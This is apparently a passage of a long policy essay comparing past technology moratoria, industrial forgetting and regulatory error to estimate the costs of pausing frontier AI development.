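Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, usually to learn what natural strains might do. In January 2012, after two teams had made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets through the air, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The halt lasted a year, according to Akst in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

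The government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents in US laboratories. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Under the announcement (U.S. Government, 2014), the pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on such research. Officials expected to spend six months taking advice and three months writing the policy. Meanwhile, the head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

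The federal pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. An advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and finished its recommendations in June 2016, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Officials took another 18 months to produce a six-page procedure for reviewing proposals. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) announced the end of the pause on the day the procedure came out. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the bird flu studies, told CIDRAP that his team would now propose experiments it could not do during the pause.

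Experts still disagreed about the risks. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University said he would have liked to see the new procedure working before the pause ended. The pause had also been only partial. NIH's director said the agency had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Reason (2025) reports that the review panel examined only a handful of experiments in the following years and allowed almost all of them.

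In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension. NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would accept no more applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function work. The suspension was to last at least until officials updated the previous year's oversight policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials had 120 days under the order to finish the update, but they took more than 14 months.

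The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Projects that might fall under the definition can go ahead if an independent body concludes that they don't. Both kinds of project remain suspended until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review. The policy allows 180 days for the guidance, while NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) allows 120. If the agencies finish both tasks, the suspension will end for the borderline projects and become an indefinite ban for the rest.

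### Genetically modified crops in Europe

From October 1998 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops because several governments blocked approvals, although no law had ordered a halt. In June 1999 five of them said they would continue until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it from farm to shop. The EU adopted such rules in 2003 and in May 2004 approved a modified sweetcorn for import. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina, whose farmers already grew modified crops, had complained to the World Trade Organization.

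Most approvals since then have been for imports. European farmers may still plant only one modified crop, a maize that the EU approved before the halt. In 2015 the EU allowed national governments to ban cultivation without new evidence of danger, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory.

In June 2026, the EU adopted a law on plants made with new genomic techniques, which alter a plant's own genes at a chosen place or add genes from a related plant. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change to EU rules on modified organisms in three decades. The law exempts some of these plants from the older rules and lowers the risk assessment requirements for others. Governments may still ban farmers from growing plants in the second group, as ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*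 notes. The older rules apply to all of these plants until July 2028, according to the European Commission. That is almost 30 years after the halt began, and the new law does not ease the rules for crops with genes from unrelated species.

### Supersonic flight

In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to protect people from sonic booms. It limited speed rather than booms because researchers did not know how strong a boom people would tolerate, and nobody could monitor booms well enough to enforce a limit. The FAA recognised even then that aircraft might someday fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. It offered special permits for test flights that might prove this, but never said what result would end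 the ban.

The FAA began looking at noise standards for new supersonic aircraft in 1986, made a proposal in 1990 and withdrew it in 1994, saying it needed more research. Congress took up the subject in 2018, and in 2021 the agency made test permits easier to get. In June 2025 President Trump ordered it to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *US Paves Way for Supersonic Jets to Zoom Over Land Again*. The FAA took a year just to publish a proposal, which would let an aircraft fly at any speed if the pressure of its boom at ground level stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot.

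The ban on supersonic flight over land was still in force in late August, after the public comment period had closed (DLA Piper, 2026). A bill to end it passed the House in March (Office of Congressman Troy Nehls, *House Passes Nehls’ Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight*, 2026) and a Senate committee in July (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper, Bennet, Colleagues Celebrate Bipartisan Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act Clearing Committee*, 2026). Trump's order sets June 2027 as the date for final noise standards (Greenberg Traurig, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*).

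Better technology made it possible to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land, but politicians ordered the repeal before the main public study was complete. In late October, NASA had not yet flown its quiet X-59 aircraft over towns and asked residents what they heard, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026).

### Nuclear power in Germany

A 2002 law committed Germany to closing its nuclear reactors, but in late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended their working lives by an average of 12 years. In March 2011, after Fukushima, Merkel put a three-month moratorium on the extension and had the seven oldest reactors shut down for checks.

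In May, engineers on the reactor safety commission found that German plants were fairly robust, but an ethics commission that included church leaders and social scientists recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years. On 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every plant by 2022. The seven old reactors never restarted, and the country's last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy shortage.

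This moratorium expired on schedule and parliament replaced it with a permanent law, although Barnett treats it as an example of extension. The short deadline made politicians decide while the accident was still on voters' minds. Within two weeks of Merkel's announcement of the moratorium, her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg to a coalition led by the Greens.

### Human germline editing

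Germline editing changes the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos, so any resulting child and its descendants inherit the change. Several countries prohibited it long before anyone could do it well, and a 1997 European convention also forbids it. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit of scientists said that using it to create children would be irresponsible until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed on the purpose. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui ignored this and in 2018 announced the birth of twins from edited embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

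Researchers have learned a great deal about gene editing since 2015. Doctors now use it to treat patients with inherited blood diseases, and some countries allow laboratories to edit embryos that will not be implanted. But no country has expressly legalised starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

Since 2015, a clause in the annual US budget has stopped the FDA from considering trials that would involve edited embryos. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept renewing it. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee put it back within weeks.

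### How well the two categories fit

Three of the six cases fit Barnett's claim. Scientists soon lifted the recombinant DNA moratorium, and the restrictions on German reactors and edited embryos became lasting bans. The other three are harder to classify. The gain-of-function pause ended, but not quickly, and was later reinstated. The EU resumed approving genetically modified crops, while many of its members banned them at home. The supersonic rule began as an indefinite ban, and the government may repeal it after more than half a century.

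The moratoria that ended also left restrictions behind. In biology, review of individual projects replaced the halts of 1974 and 2014, so researchers did not regain the freedom they had before. The FDA's halt on genetic screening ended similarly. In 2013 the agency told 23andMe to stop selling health reports based on customers' DNA, and since 2015 it has let some of them back onto the market after review.

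If a pause on frontier AI followed this pattern, a licensing system would replace it. How much that system restricted AI would depend on how often the regulator approved applications. The American panel approved almost every gain-of-function experiment it reviewed, whereas EU governments have let farmers plant very few genetically modified crops.

### What the halts that ended had in common

The recombinant DNA and 2014 gain-of-function halts, which both ended, covered only a few kinds of experiment. But a narrow halt can also last, because few people lose by it. Germline editing has few potential customers, and after Concorde there were no supersonic airliners whose owners might have campaigned against the speed limit.

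Researchers fully controlled only the 1974 and 2012 halts, both of which ended within about a year. In 2014 they advised the government, which made the decision. Researchers have also led the international discussion of germline editing, but they cannot repeal the laws against it. Putting researchers in charge therefore seems to help end a halt mainly when the halt is voluntary.

Exit conditions helped when officials could meet them by writing rules. The American government said it would resume funding once it had a new policy, and the blocking governments in Europe asked for labels and tracing. Neither condition required proof that the technology was safe. By contrast, the summit's condition for germline editing requires society to agree, and there is no obvious way to tell when it has. A procedural condition for ending an AI pause would avoid the demand for proof that worries Barnett, but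 meeting it would not show that the danger had passed.

People kept learning about the halted technology in some form during all six halts, but this hastened the end of only one or two. Work with weakened bacteria helped lead NIH to relax its guidelines. The ban on supersonic aircraft has lasted 53 years, even though test permits were available from the beginning. Germany could observe reactors in France throughout its own halt.

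Short pauses often lasted much longer than planned. The 60-day halt on bird flu research lasted about six times as long as intended, and the nine-month funding pause lasted more than four times as long. In 2025, officials took nearly four times as long as the president had allowed just to write the policy needed to end the suspension. A six-month AI pause that overran by similar factors would last about two to three years. But all three examples come from one field and largely one country, and OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses show that a company can pause briefly and then resume.

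### How much six cases can tell

Writers remember these six moratoria because they were either model successes or long disputes. They rarely mention moratoria that lapsed without controversy, so nobody can calculate a rate of repeal from the remembered cases. Three of the six, those on supersonic flight, German reactors and edited embryos, were still in force after ten years. Even if the six were a random sample, the true share of moratoria that last ten years could plausibly be anywhere between about 12 and 88 per cent.

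Like other survival rates, this one does not measure r directly, because someone who thinks germline editing is still too dangerous will see its ban as a success. But the cases show that a planned three-month halt can be followed by a permanent ban, and that a ban without an end date can come close to repeal after 50 years.

Gain-of-function research is the closest parallel to frontier AI. The feared accident is rare but could spread around the world, and experts disagree about how likely it is. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out in 2017 that some questions about a virus "can uniquely be answered with dangerous experiments", and some questions about AI may likewise require experiments on powerful models. The US government could stop most of the virus research by withholding grants, but this wouldn't stop AI companies, which pay for their own training runs. They also have far more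 money than virologists to campaign for an end to a pause.

The limit on supersonic flight resembles one common way of regulating AI. The FAA limited speed because it could not regulate noise directly, and the limit stayed after engineers had found ways to make supersonic flight quieter. Regulators who limit computing power are using it as a stand-in for danger, and their limit would still apply to large models if developers learned to make them safe. Peter Barnett warns that algorithmic progress could also let dangerous models fall below the limit.

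A pause imposed after an AI disaster would probably resemble Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power, which politicians had to make within months while voters were frightened. A worldwide pause has no close precedent among the moratoria that ended. No country would still be using the technology, so there would be nowhere to compare with and no foreign users to press for change, as three exporting countries did when they challenged the EU's moratorium on genetically modified crops at the World Trade Organization.

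## What stays lost after a restriction is lifted

The United States may soon allow supersonic flight over land again, but no supersonic airliner is in service. Repeal restores a legal right, but by then people may lack the engineers, suppliers and investors to use it. In the two-period example, k was the share of the benefit that people recover after a restriction ends. With a loss of 100 and a government certain to lift the restriction, waiting was worthwhile only if k was above 89 per cent.

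The example already counts the benefits people miss during the restriction as the lost first period, separately from k. The value of k falls if development after the restriction goes worse than it would have gone from the same point without a halt.

### How fast a factory forgets

Engineers have known since the 1930s that the more aircraft a factory has built, the less labour it needs for each one. By the usual rule, each doubling of total output cuts the labour per plane by 20 per cent. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, and the labour per plane followed this pattern at first. The 112th plane took about a sixth of the labour of the first. The labour per plane then rose again, even though Lockheed was still gaining practice.

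Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), attributes most of the rise to organizational forgetting, the loss of a company's production experience over time. Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Aircraft makers lay people off in a slump and often can't get the same workers back. Union rules also let senior staff move into other people's jobs, so filling one vacancy could change the work of as many as ten people. Benkard assumed that a company keeps a fixed share of its experience each month and adds the planes it has just built. From Lockheed's records he estimated that share at 96 per cent:

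new experience = 0.96 × old experience + planes built.

A company that builds nothing for a year keeps 0.96¹², or 61 per cent, of its experience, and after three years it keeps about 23 per cent. Benkard also estimated that doubling experience cuts labour by 35 to 40 per cent, so a factory that reopened after three years would need roughly two and a half to three times as much labour per plane as before.

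The factory would also relearn. If it returned to its earlier steady rate of production, the formula implies that it would have half its old experience after 11 months and 90 per cent after a little over four years. It would average 84 per cent over the first ten years. Forgetting on this scale makes the first planes after a restart expensive, but the loss is temporary if somebody pays for them.

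Other economists think Benkard's estimate of forgetting is too high. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked for Lockheed's competitor McDonnell Douglas. Costs at both companies rose slightly around strikes and then quickly returned to normal. When they accounted for strikes and parts shortages, forgetting explained much less of the rise in Lockheed's costs, though they had to estimate Lockheed's shortages indirectly. But managers stay and keep the production line going during a strike, while many would leave during a ban lasting several years, so the strikes are better evidence about short halts than long ones.

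### How a temporary ban can have a permanent effect

A company can relearn a skill by using it again, but it may not win back customers who have settled on something else. Economists call it path dependence when earlier choices keep shaping later ones after the reasons for them have gone. Arthur (1983) shows how this can happen even if everyone chooses sensibly, in the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

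In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose half the people naturally prefer A, and get

- 10 + 0.1 × (number of earlier users of A) from choosing A
- 8 + 0.1 × (number of earlier users of B) from choosing B.

In a simple model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Each existing user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for the next person. Half of the people value A at 2 more than B, and the other half prefer B by the same margin. At first everyone follows their own preference, and the lead shifts back and forth with the order in which people arrive. But once one technology is more than 20 users ahead, even people who prefer the other do better by joining the majority. Everyone then chooses the leader, so the lead keeps growing. When it reaches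 100, a subsidy for the losing technology has to exceed 8 before anyone will choose it.

If technologies A and B are level and a government bans A until 21 more people have chosen, all 21 take B, and B keeps the market after the ban ends. Banning both for the same time would only have delayed the contest. A restriction that covers everyone may therefore do less lasting damage than one that covers only some competitors.

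Arthur assumes that people keep whatever they first choose. This assumption fits power stations better than AI models, because many businesses can switch to another company's model without rebuilding their software.

Cowan applied the theory to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). Most commercial reactors use ordinary "light" water, although Cowan reports that experts considered other designs better. The US Navy had chosen light water for its submarines, and the companies that developed those reactors then sold similar ones to electricity companies. According to the summary of Cowan's work in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), heavy-water reactors, which use water containing a heavier form of hydrogen, initially had lower running costs and were probably safer, but only Canada stayed with them.

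### The gap in American reactor building

More than 90 per cent of the reactors operating in the United States in 2024 were built in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the US Department of Energy's *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff*. Twelve started up in 1974 alone. After 1996 the country added no reactors for twenty years, and the one that opened in 2016 had been started in 1973. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that one of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first built from scratch in more than three decades.

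The restart went badly. One of the two projects begun after the gap, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, ended in 2017 after its owners had spent $9 billion. The other, Vogtle, was seven years late and $17 billion over budget by May 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Its two new reactors entered commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024 (S&P Global, 2024).

Lost capacity seems to have caused much of this. The Department of Energy lists an immature supply chain and an untrained workforce among Vogtle's biggest problems, along with a design that was incomplete when building began. Its earlier *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2023) also mentions high turnover and absenteeism. At times between 40 and 80 per cent of the components failed their tests, according to Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*, and prefabricated sections of the plant arrived late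 or unfinished.

Vogtle's builders also relearned quickly. The US Department of Energy estimates that the second new reactor cost 20 per cent less than the first, and says the project trained more than 30,000 workers. But when the first new reactor was finished, no American company had ordered another plant where those workers could use their experience.

### How much was due to regulation

The American nuclear industry overran its budgets even when it had plenty of experience, which counts against lost experience as the explanation for Vogtle's costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which American plants begun after 1970 overran their budgets by an average of 241 per cent, not counting interest. Vogtle's overrun in 2023 was about 120 per cent of its initial $14 billion estimate. The two figures measure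 slightly different things, but they don't suggest that the gap in construction made American builders worse at keeping to a budget.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also compared plants of the same design, for four standard designs. Costs rose as more plants of each design were built, and the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings.

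IFP, a think tank that wants faster technological progress, takes the same 72 per cent as a sign that regulation was to blame, because new rules required more engineers and managers. The political scientist Roger Pielke also holds government responsible, writing in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the rise in costs "reflected policy choice" and was never inevitable. A federal cost database partly supported this view in 1988. It attributed the rise to a proliferation of safety rules and to repeated rework as the rules changed, but it also mentioned inflexible quality controls and low morale.

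The rules were only part of the cause. The cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute only part of that increase to safety regulation. Workers building recent plants were as little as one-thirteenth as productive as the industry had expected. The Department of Energy counts more than 50 commercial designs, which left builders few chances to apply what they had learned.

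Demand mattered as well. American reactor orders dried up five years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. Growth in electricity use slowed in the 1970s, and companies no longer needed all the plants they had planned. In the 1980s, the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, examined demand and regulation together and paid close attention to how well electricity companies managed construction. By then, the office wrote, nuclear power was an option "no electric utility would seriously consider".

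The answer affects how much of the nuclear story belongs in an estimate of k. If strict rules made reactors expensive and are still in force, the government's failure to lift them belongs in r, the chance that a restriction stays. Only the shortage of skilled workers and reliable suppliers would remain after repeal. Critics who treat Vogtle's entire overrun as evidence of permanent loss, and also cite nuclear rules as an example of regulatory lock-in, count part of the damage twice.

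### What one country loses and what the world loses

South Korea kept building reactors, and its construction costs fell from $3,527 per kilowatt of capacity for the first, begun in 1972, to $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997, according to AEI's edition of *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* Later, larger reactors cost between $1,762 and $2,061 per kilowatt. All figures are in 2010 dollars.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such figures. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that the trend differed widely between countries and periods. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accused them of selecting data and of leaving out interest, which is a large cost when a project runs late.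 Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused rising costs with cost overruns. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that hardly anyone has independently verified the cost data from China, Japan and South Korea. Completion dates are harder to misstate than costs, though, and they also report that all three countries have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990.

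South Korea had its own partial halt in 2017, when a new president suspended plans for several reactors, including two at the Shin-Hanul plant. His successor revived those two in 2022, and construction began in 2024. Korean companies still had experienced crews because they had kept working on reactors already under way at home and on four in the United Arab Emirates.

Other countries kept building nuclear plants after the United States stopped, as the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* points out. American buyers could still get modern reactors, though America had lost much of the industry that made them. Vogtle's owners, for example, bought their reactor vessels from a South Korean manufacturer. Similarly, Europeans import genetically modified crops, though many of their governments ban growing them. A national restriction can therefore do lasting harm to an industry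 while the industry's customers recover most of what they lost. After a worldwide halt, nobody would have a working industry to buy from, but no country would have overtaken another.

### What AI developers would lose during a halt

Nobody has measured forgetting at an AI company. The closest equivalent to Lockheed's experience is probably the skill of running a training job on tens of thousands of chips. Engineers learn much of it by dealing with failures, and they don't write all of it down. If they lost it at the rate Lockheed did, about 38 per cent would remain after a two-year halt.

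The loss of expertise would probably be smaller. AI companies store their code and detailed records of past training runs, and new staff can use the companies' models to make sense of both. If a halt covered only frontier training, engineers could still train smaller models and run large ones. Much of their experience would have gone out of date even without a halt, because methods change so fast. Benkard estimated that even two versions of the same airliner shared only about 70 per cent of their production tasks. Under a limit on all large-scale computing, by contrast, engineers would have little left to practise on, and many would find other work.

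Investors would lose money on idle equipment. If a chip is useful for five years, leaving it unused for two wastes 40 per cent of its life. But during a halt on frontier training, owners could still rent out their chips to run existing models. Factories that make the best AI chips would stay open because they also make processors for phones and ordinary computers. Suppliers that sell only to AI data centres would be at greater risk of closing.

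Fear of another ban could do more lasting damage. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and would bring in $3 billion a year for five years, or $15 billion in all. If investors see a 20 per cent chance each year of a new ban that ends this income for good, the expected total falls to about $8.1 billion, which is below the cost of construction, and nobody builds it. A government that can lift a restriction quickly can often reimpose it just as quickly, as American virologists found in 2025. The forum writer wolajacy expects a long slump after any pause, but that risk depends partly on whether investors believe the restriction is over. AI research recovered from the funding slumps of the 1970s and around 1990, but each recovery took years.

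A country that halts alone may also lose its lead. If a rival needs about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimates, it could be two years ahead after a three-year national halt, and customers around the world could be using its models. Under Arthur's model, those customers might stay with the rival. But if they can switch easily, a company that later builds a better model could win them back.

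### What would still be there afterwards

Published methods would survive a halt. The weights of existing models would too, unless the law made companies delete them. Developers could start again from their last model without repeating the work that produced it. Lockheed could not do the same, because its workers had to build every new plane by hand.

Chips would also keep improving during a halt that covered only training. In Gan's model, a developer that pauses for a year puts its additional computing power into safety research and stays a year behind. If developers used that power to catch up instead, k could exceed 100 per cent for a while, though a sudden jump in ability might make their models less safe. A halt that also stopped chip production and research would remove this advantage.

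### When an unsafe design persists

Regulating too little can also create path dependence. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans warns that one technology can get so far ahead that switching away from it is costly if it turns out to be harmful. His example is petrol cars, which dominated the market for decades after people knew that they polluted more than electric ones. In AI, businesses might reorganise around agents that work for weeks without supervision, while designs that are easier to supervise get few users and little investment. If a legislature then banned those agents as unsafe, no good replacement would be ready.

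Gans finds that it is not always best for governments to hold back the leading design or pay for research on the alternatives, because developers can instead improve the leading design until it is worth using despite the harm. If the design does harm worth 15 and each improvement adds a benefit of 10, people should abandon it after one improvement but keep it after two. He therefore thinks that outright bans can sacrifice large benefits, and that making developers liable for harm often works better.

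This remedy depends on the harm staying the same size as the design improves, as it does in Gans's main model. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assumed that a more capable technology does more damage. If they are right about frontier AI, improving an unsafe design would entrench the danger along with the benefits. Liability also fails if the harm is so great that no developer could pay for it, or that nobody is left to claim compensation.

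### A range for k

The table gives rough judgements of k, as percentages, for the first ten years after a restriction ends. They assume that the restriction really has ended and that AI has turned out to be safe.

| Length of halt | One country: its users | One country: its AI industry | Worldwide: frontier training only | Worldwide: training, research and AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 98–100 | 85–100 | 98–100 | 95–100 |
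| Two years | 95–100 | 40–85 | 90–100 | 80–95 |
| Ten years | 85–100 | 5–50 | 75–100 | 50–85 |
| Thirty years | 80–100 | 0–40 | 60–95 | 30–80 |

The figures for users are high because people could buy foreign AI as soon as their own government allowed it. They would be lower if foreign governments stopped their companies from selling it. For halts of up to ten years, the figures for a national industry have the widest ranges because they depend on how loyal customers would be to its rivals.

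Forgetting explains only part of the loss in the last column. At Lockheed's rate, a company that had forgotten everything and then resumed at full speed would still average about 80 per cent of its old experience over the next ten years. The lower figures also reflect investors who stay away, suppliers who have closed, and a slow restart like the one in American nuclear construction.

A two-year worldwide halt on frontier training alone would keep k above the 89 per cent required in the two-period example, and a ten-year halt might too. If the halt also covered research and chips, k could fall below 89 per cent within two years and would almost certainly be below it after ten.

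## Whether each mistake would be noticed in time

A legislature can repeal a mistaken AI restriction in an afternoon, but it won't do so if nobody realises that the restriction is a mistake. The chance that a restriction ends when it should, 1 − r, is therefore the product of two other chances:

1 − r = n × c,

where n is the chance that people notice the mistake and c is the chance that the government corrects it once they have. Party politics and the groups that profit from a rule mostly lower c, but a low n does just as much damage. If both chances are 80 per cent, r is 36 per cent. To keep r below 11 per cent, the limit in the two-period example with a loss of 100, both would have to be about 94 per cent.

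Correcting underregulation also has a deadline, because somebody has to notice the dangerous system and stop it before the catastrophe. When the loss was 1,000, leaving AI unrestricted was as good as a well-timed restriction only if authorities had a 91 per cent chance of doing both, which would require roughly a 95 per cent chance of each.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge made a similar division in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge thought people could avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they knew about them and could still change the technology. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but they could not foresee the pollution. Now people know about the pollution, but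 changing the cars is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, gives the usual explanation that many effects become evident only after people use a technology on a large scale.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and cheaply, then correct at little expense. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the warning signs he looked for, including long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the space shuttle. Frontier AI has at least the last three, since a single training run can occupy an enormous data centre full of purpose-built chips.

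Croy objects that the advice is hard to follow because keeping a decision correctable costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, or known that it was worth monitoring. If people can't predict the harm, they may be paying for the ability to correct mistakes that turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy thinks harm can be predicted to varying degrees. The makers of electric cars in 1990 could foresee far more than the carmakers of 1908, and Croy argues that people should pay more for flexibility when they have reason to expect serious trouble.

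Both sides of the AI debate can use Collingridge's definition. Extinction fails every part of it. A restriction passes only if its mistakes show quickly, and some mistakes are hard to notice because their effects seem to confirm the original decision. Collingridge described energy planners who expect demand to grow and build more power stations. Consumers then get used to the extra supply, and the forecast seems to have been right. A strict AI licensing system could have a similar effect. Developers who expected a refusal would stop applying, and officials might conclude from the short queue that few people wanted stronger models.

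### Why missing benefits are hard to see

People who study drug regulation call it a type I error to approve a drug that is unsafe or doesn't work, and a type II error to keep a safe and effective drug off the market. Underregulation of AI corresponds to the first and overregulation to the second. *Drug Evaluations* argues that American drug testing is designed to prevent type I errors and largely ignores type II errors.

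Critics of the FDA attribute this to which victims get noticed. Reporters can find some of the people harmed by a bad drug, but when people die waiting for a good one, their families usually don't know that it would have helped. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these unnoticed deaths an "invisible graveyard". *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* mentions a rare exception, AIDS patients, who were organised and vocal enough to criticise the agency for withholding treatments.

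AI regulators might be overcautious for the same reason. But that reason applies only if reporters and voters survive a disaster to blame the officials. It is therefore a stronger reason to expect too much caution about harms that make headlines, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, than about extinction.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many new drugs a 1962 law had kept off the American market. The law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and it removed the deadline for the FDA's decision. Congress passed it after thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe and alarmed the public, although the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) reports that companies introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to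 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

That fall could have had other causes, so Peltzman built a simple model of drug introductions using data on prescriptions and spending on doctors from before the law. For the years after the law, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, and he attributed the whole gap between that and the actual number to the law. Using hospitals' choices and medical experts' opinions, he found little sign that the law had mainly kept out bad drugs. He estimated that it cost consumers the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their spending on medicines. That estimate leaves out the law's effects on drug safety, which he treated elsewhere.

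Peltzman saw no sign that political support for the law would soon fall. According to an essay published by the Cato Institute, policy experts gave attempts to measure such losses an "exceedingly chilly reception". In the formula's terms, Peltzman had raised n a little, but c stayed low.

The harm from delay is easier to see when everybody is waiting for the same product. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper, estimates that faster vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Newspapers were printing the number of deaths every day, so people could see the harm of waiting another month without a model. A restriction on frontier AI would more often delay discoveries that nobody had yet imagined, and no daily count would show the harm.

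### What Britain showed about American drugs

Peltzman's method was to blame the law for anything his model could not explain. Officials and scientists had other explanations. Researchers might have already made the easy discoveries, thalidomide might have frightened doctors and companies, and better science had made safety tests more elaborate and expensive.

All of these would have affected Britain too. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas therefore used Britain as a comparison group in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. They calculated how many new drugs each country discovered and introduced per unit of earlier research spending. The table sets each country's result for 1966–70 at 100.

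| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Drug research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, so something other than the American law was making drugs harder to discover in both countries. The additional American decline was about twofold, and a fuller statistical analysis found that the law had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 2.3. In the early 1970s, after Britain had tightened its own rules, its productivity fell faster than America's.

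The comparison was imperfect because the two industries were connected. British companies developed many drugs with American customers in mind, so the American law raised their costs too. Grabowski and colleagues conclude that their method probably understates the law's effect. A comparison with other countries would have the same problem if the United States alone halted frontier training. Those countries would get fewer American models and progress more slowly, which would make the American loss look smaller.

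### What a worldwide ban would hide

A worldwide AI ban would leave no country to serve as a comparison, as Britain did for the American drug law. Economists could still compare events after the ban with a forecast from the years before it, as Peltzman did first, but the drug figures show how misleading that method can be. Without Britain, critics could have blamed the law for the whole sixfold fall, and the FDA could have blamed all of it on a shortage of new ideas, as one of its commissioners tended to do. After a worldwide AI ban, people might overlook a large loss or exaggerate a small one.

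To recognize overregulation, people would have to notice the missing benefits and also learn that the restricted AI was safe enough to allow, because a ban could prevent large benefits and still be right. Drug regulators can learn from patients who took a rejected medicine abroad that it was safe. If no country trained frontier models, people would have to judge the safety of such models from weaker ones.

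This matters for r because the earlier estimates concerned American restrictions, which other countries need not copy. Suppose that n is 80 per cent for a mistaken national restriction and c is 50 per cent, which makes r 60 per cent. If a worldwide restriction halved n and left c unchanged, r would be 80 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but assuming that a mistaken worldwide ban would be as easy to recognise as a mistaken ban in one country would require an unusually good reason.

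### Would a catastrophe give warning?

Many harms from lax AI rules are easy to notice. People who lose money to a fraudulent chatbot complain, and a legislature can act on the complaints. Noticing the risk of a catastrophe in time depends on whether smaller accidents come first and whether people learn from them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn against relying on a good record. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch in 1986, and they think those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes prove little about the risk of a rare disaster, since a shuttle with a 10 per cent chance of failure on each launch would still survive nine in a row 39 per cent of the time.

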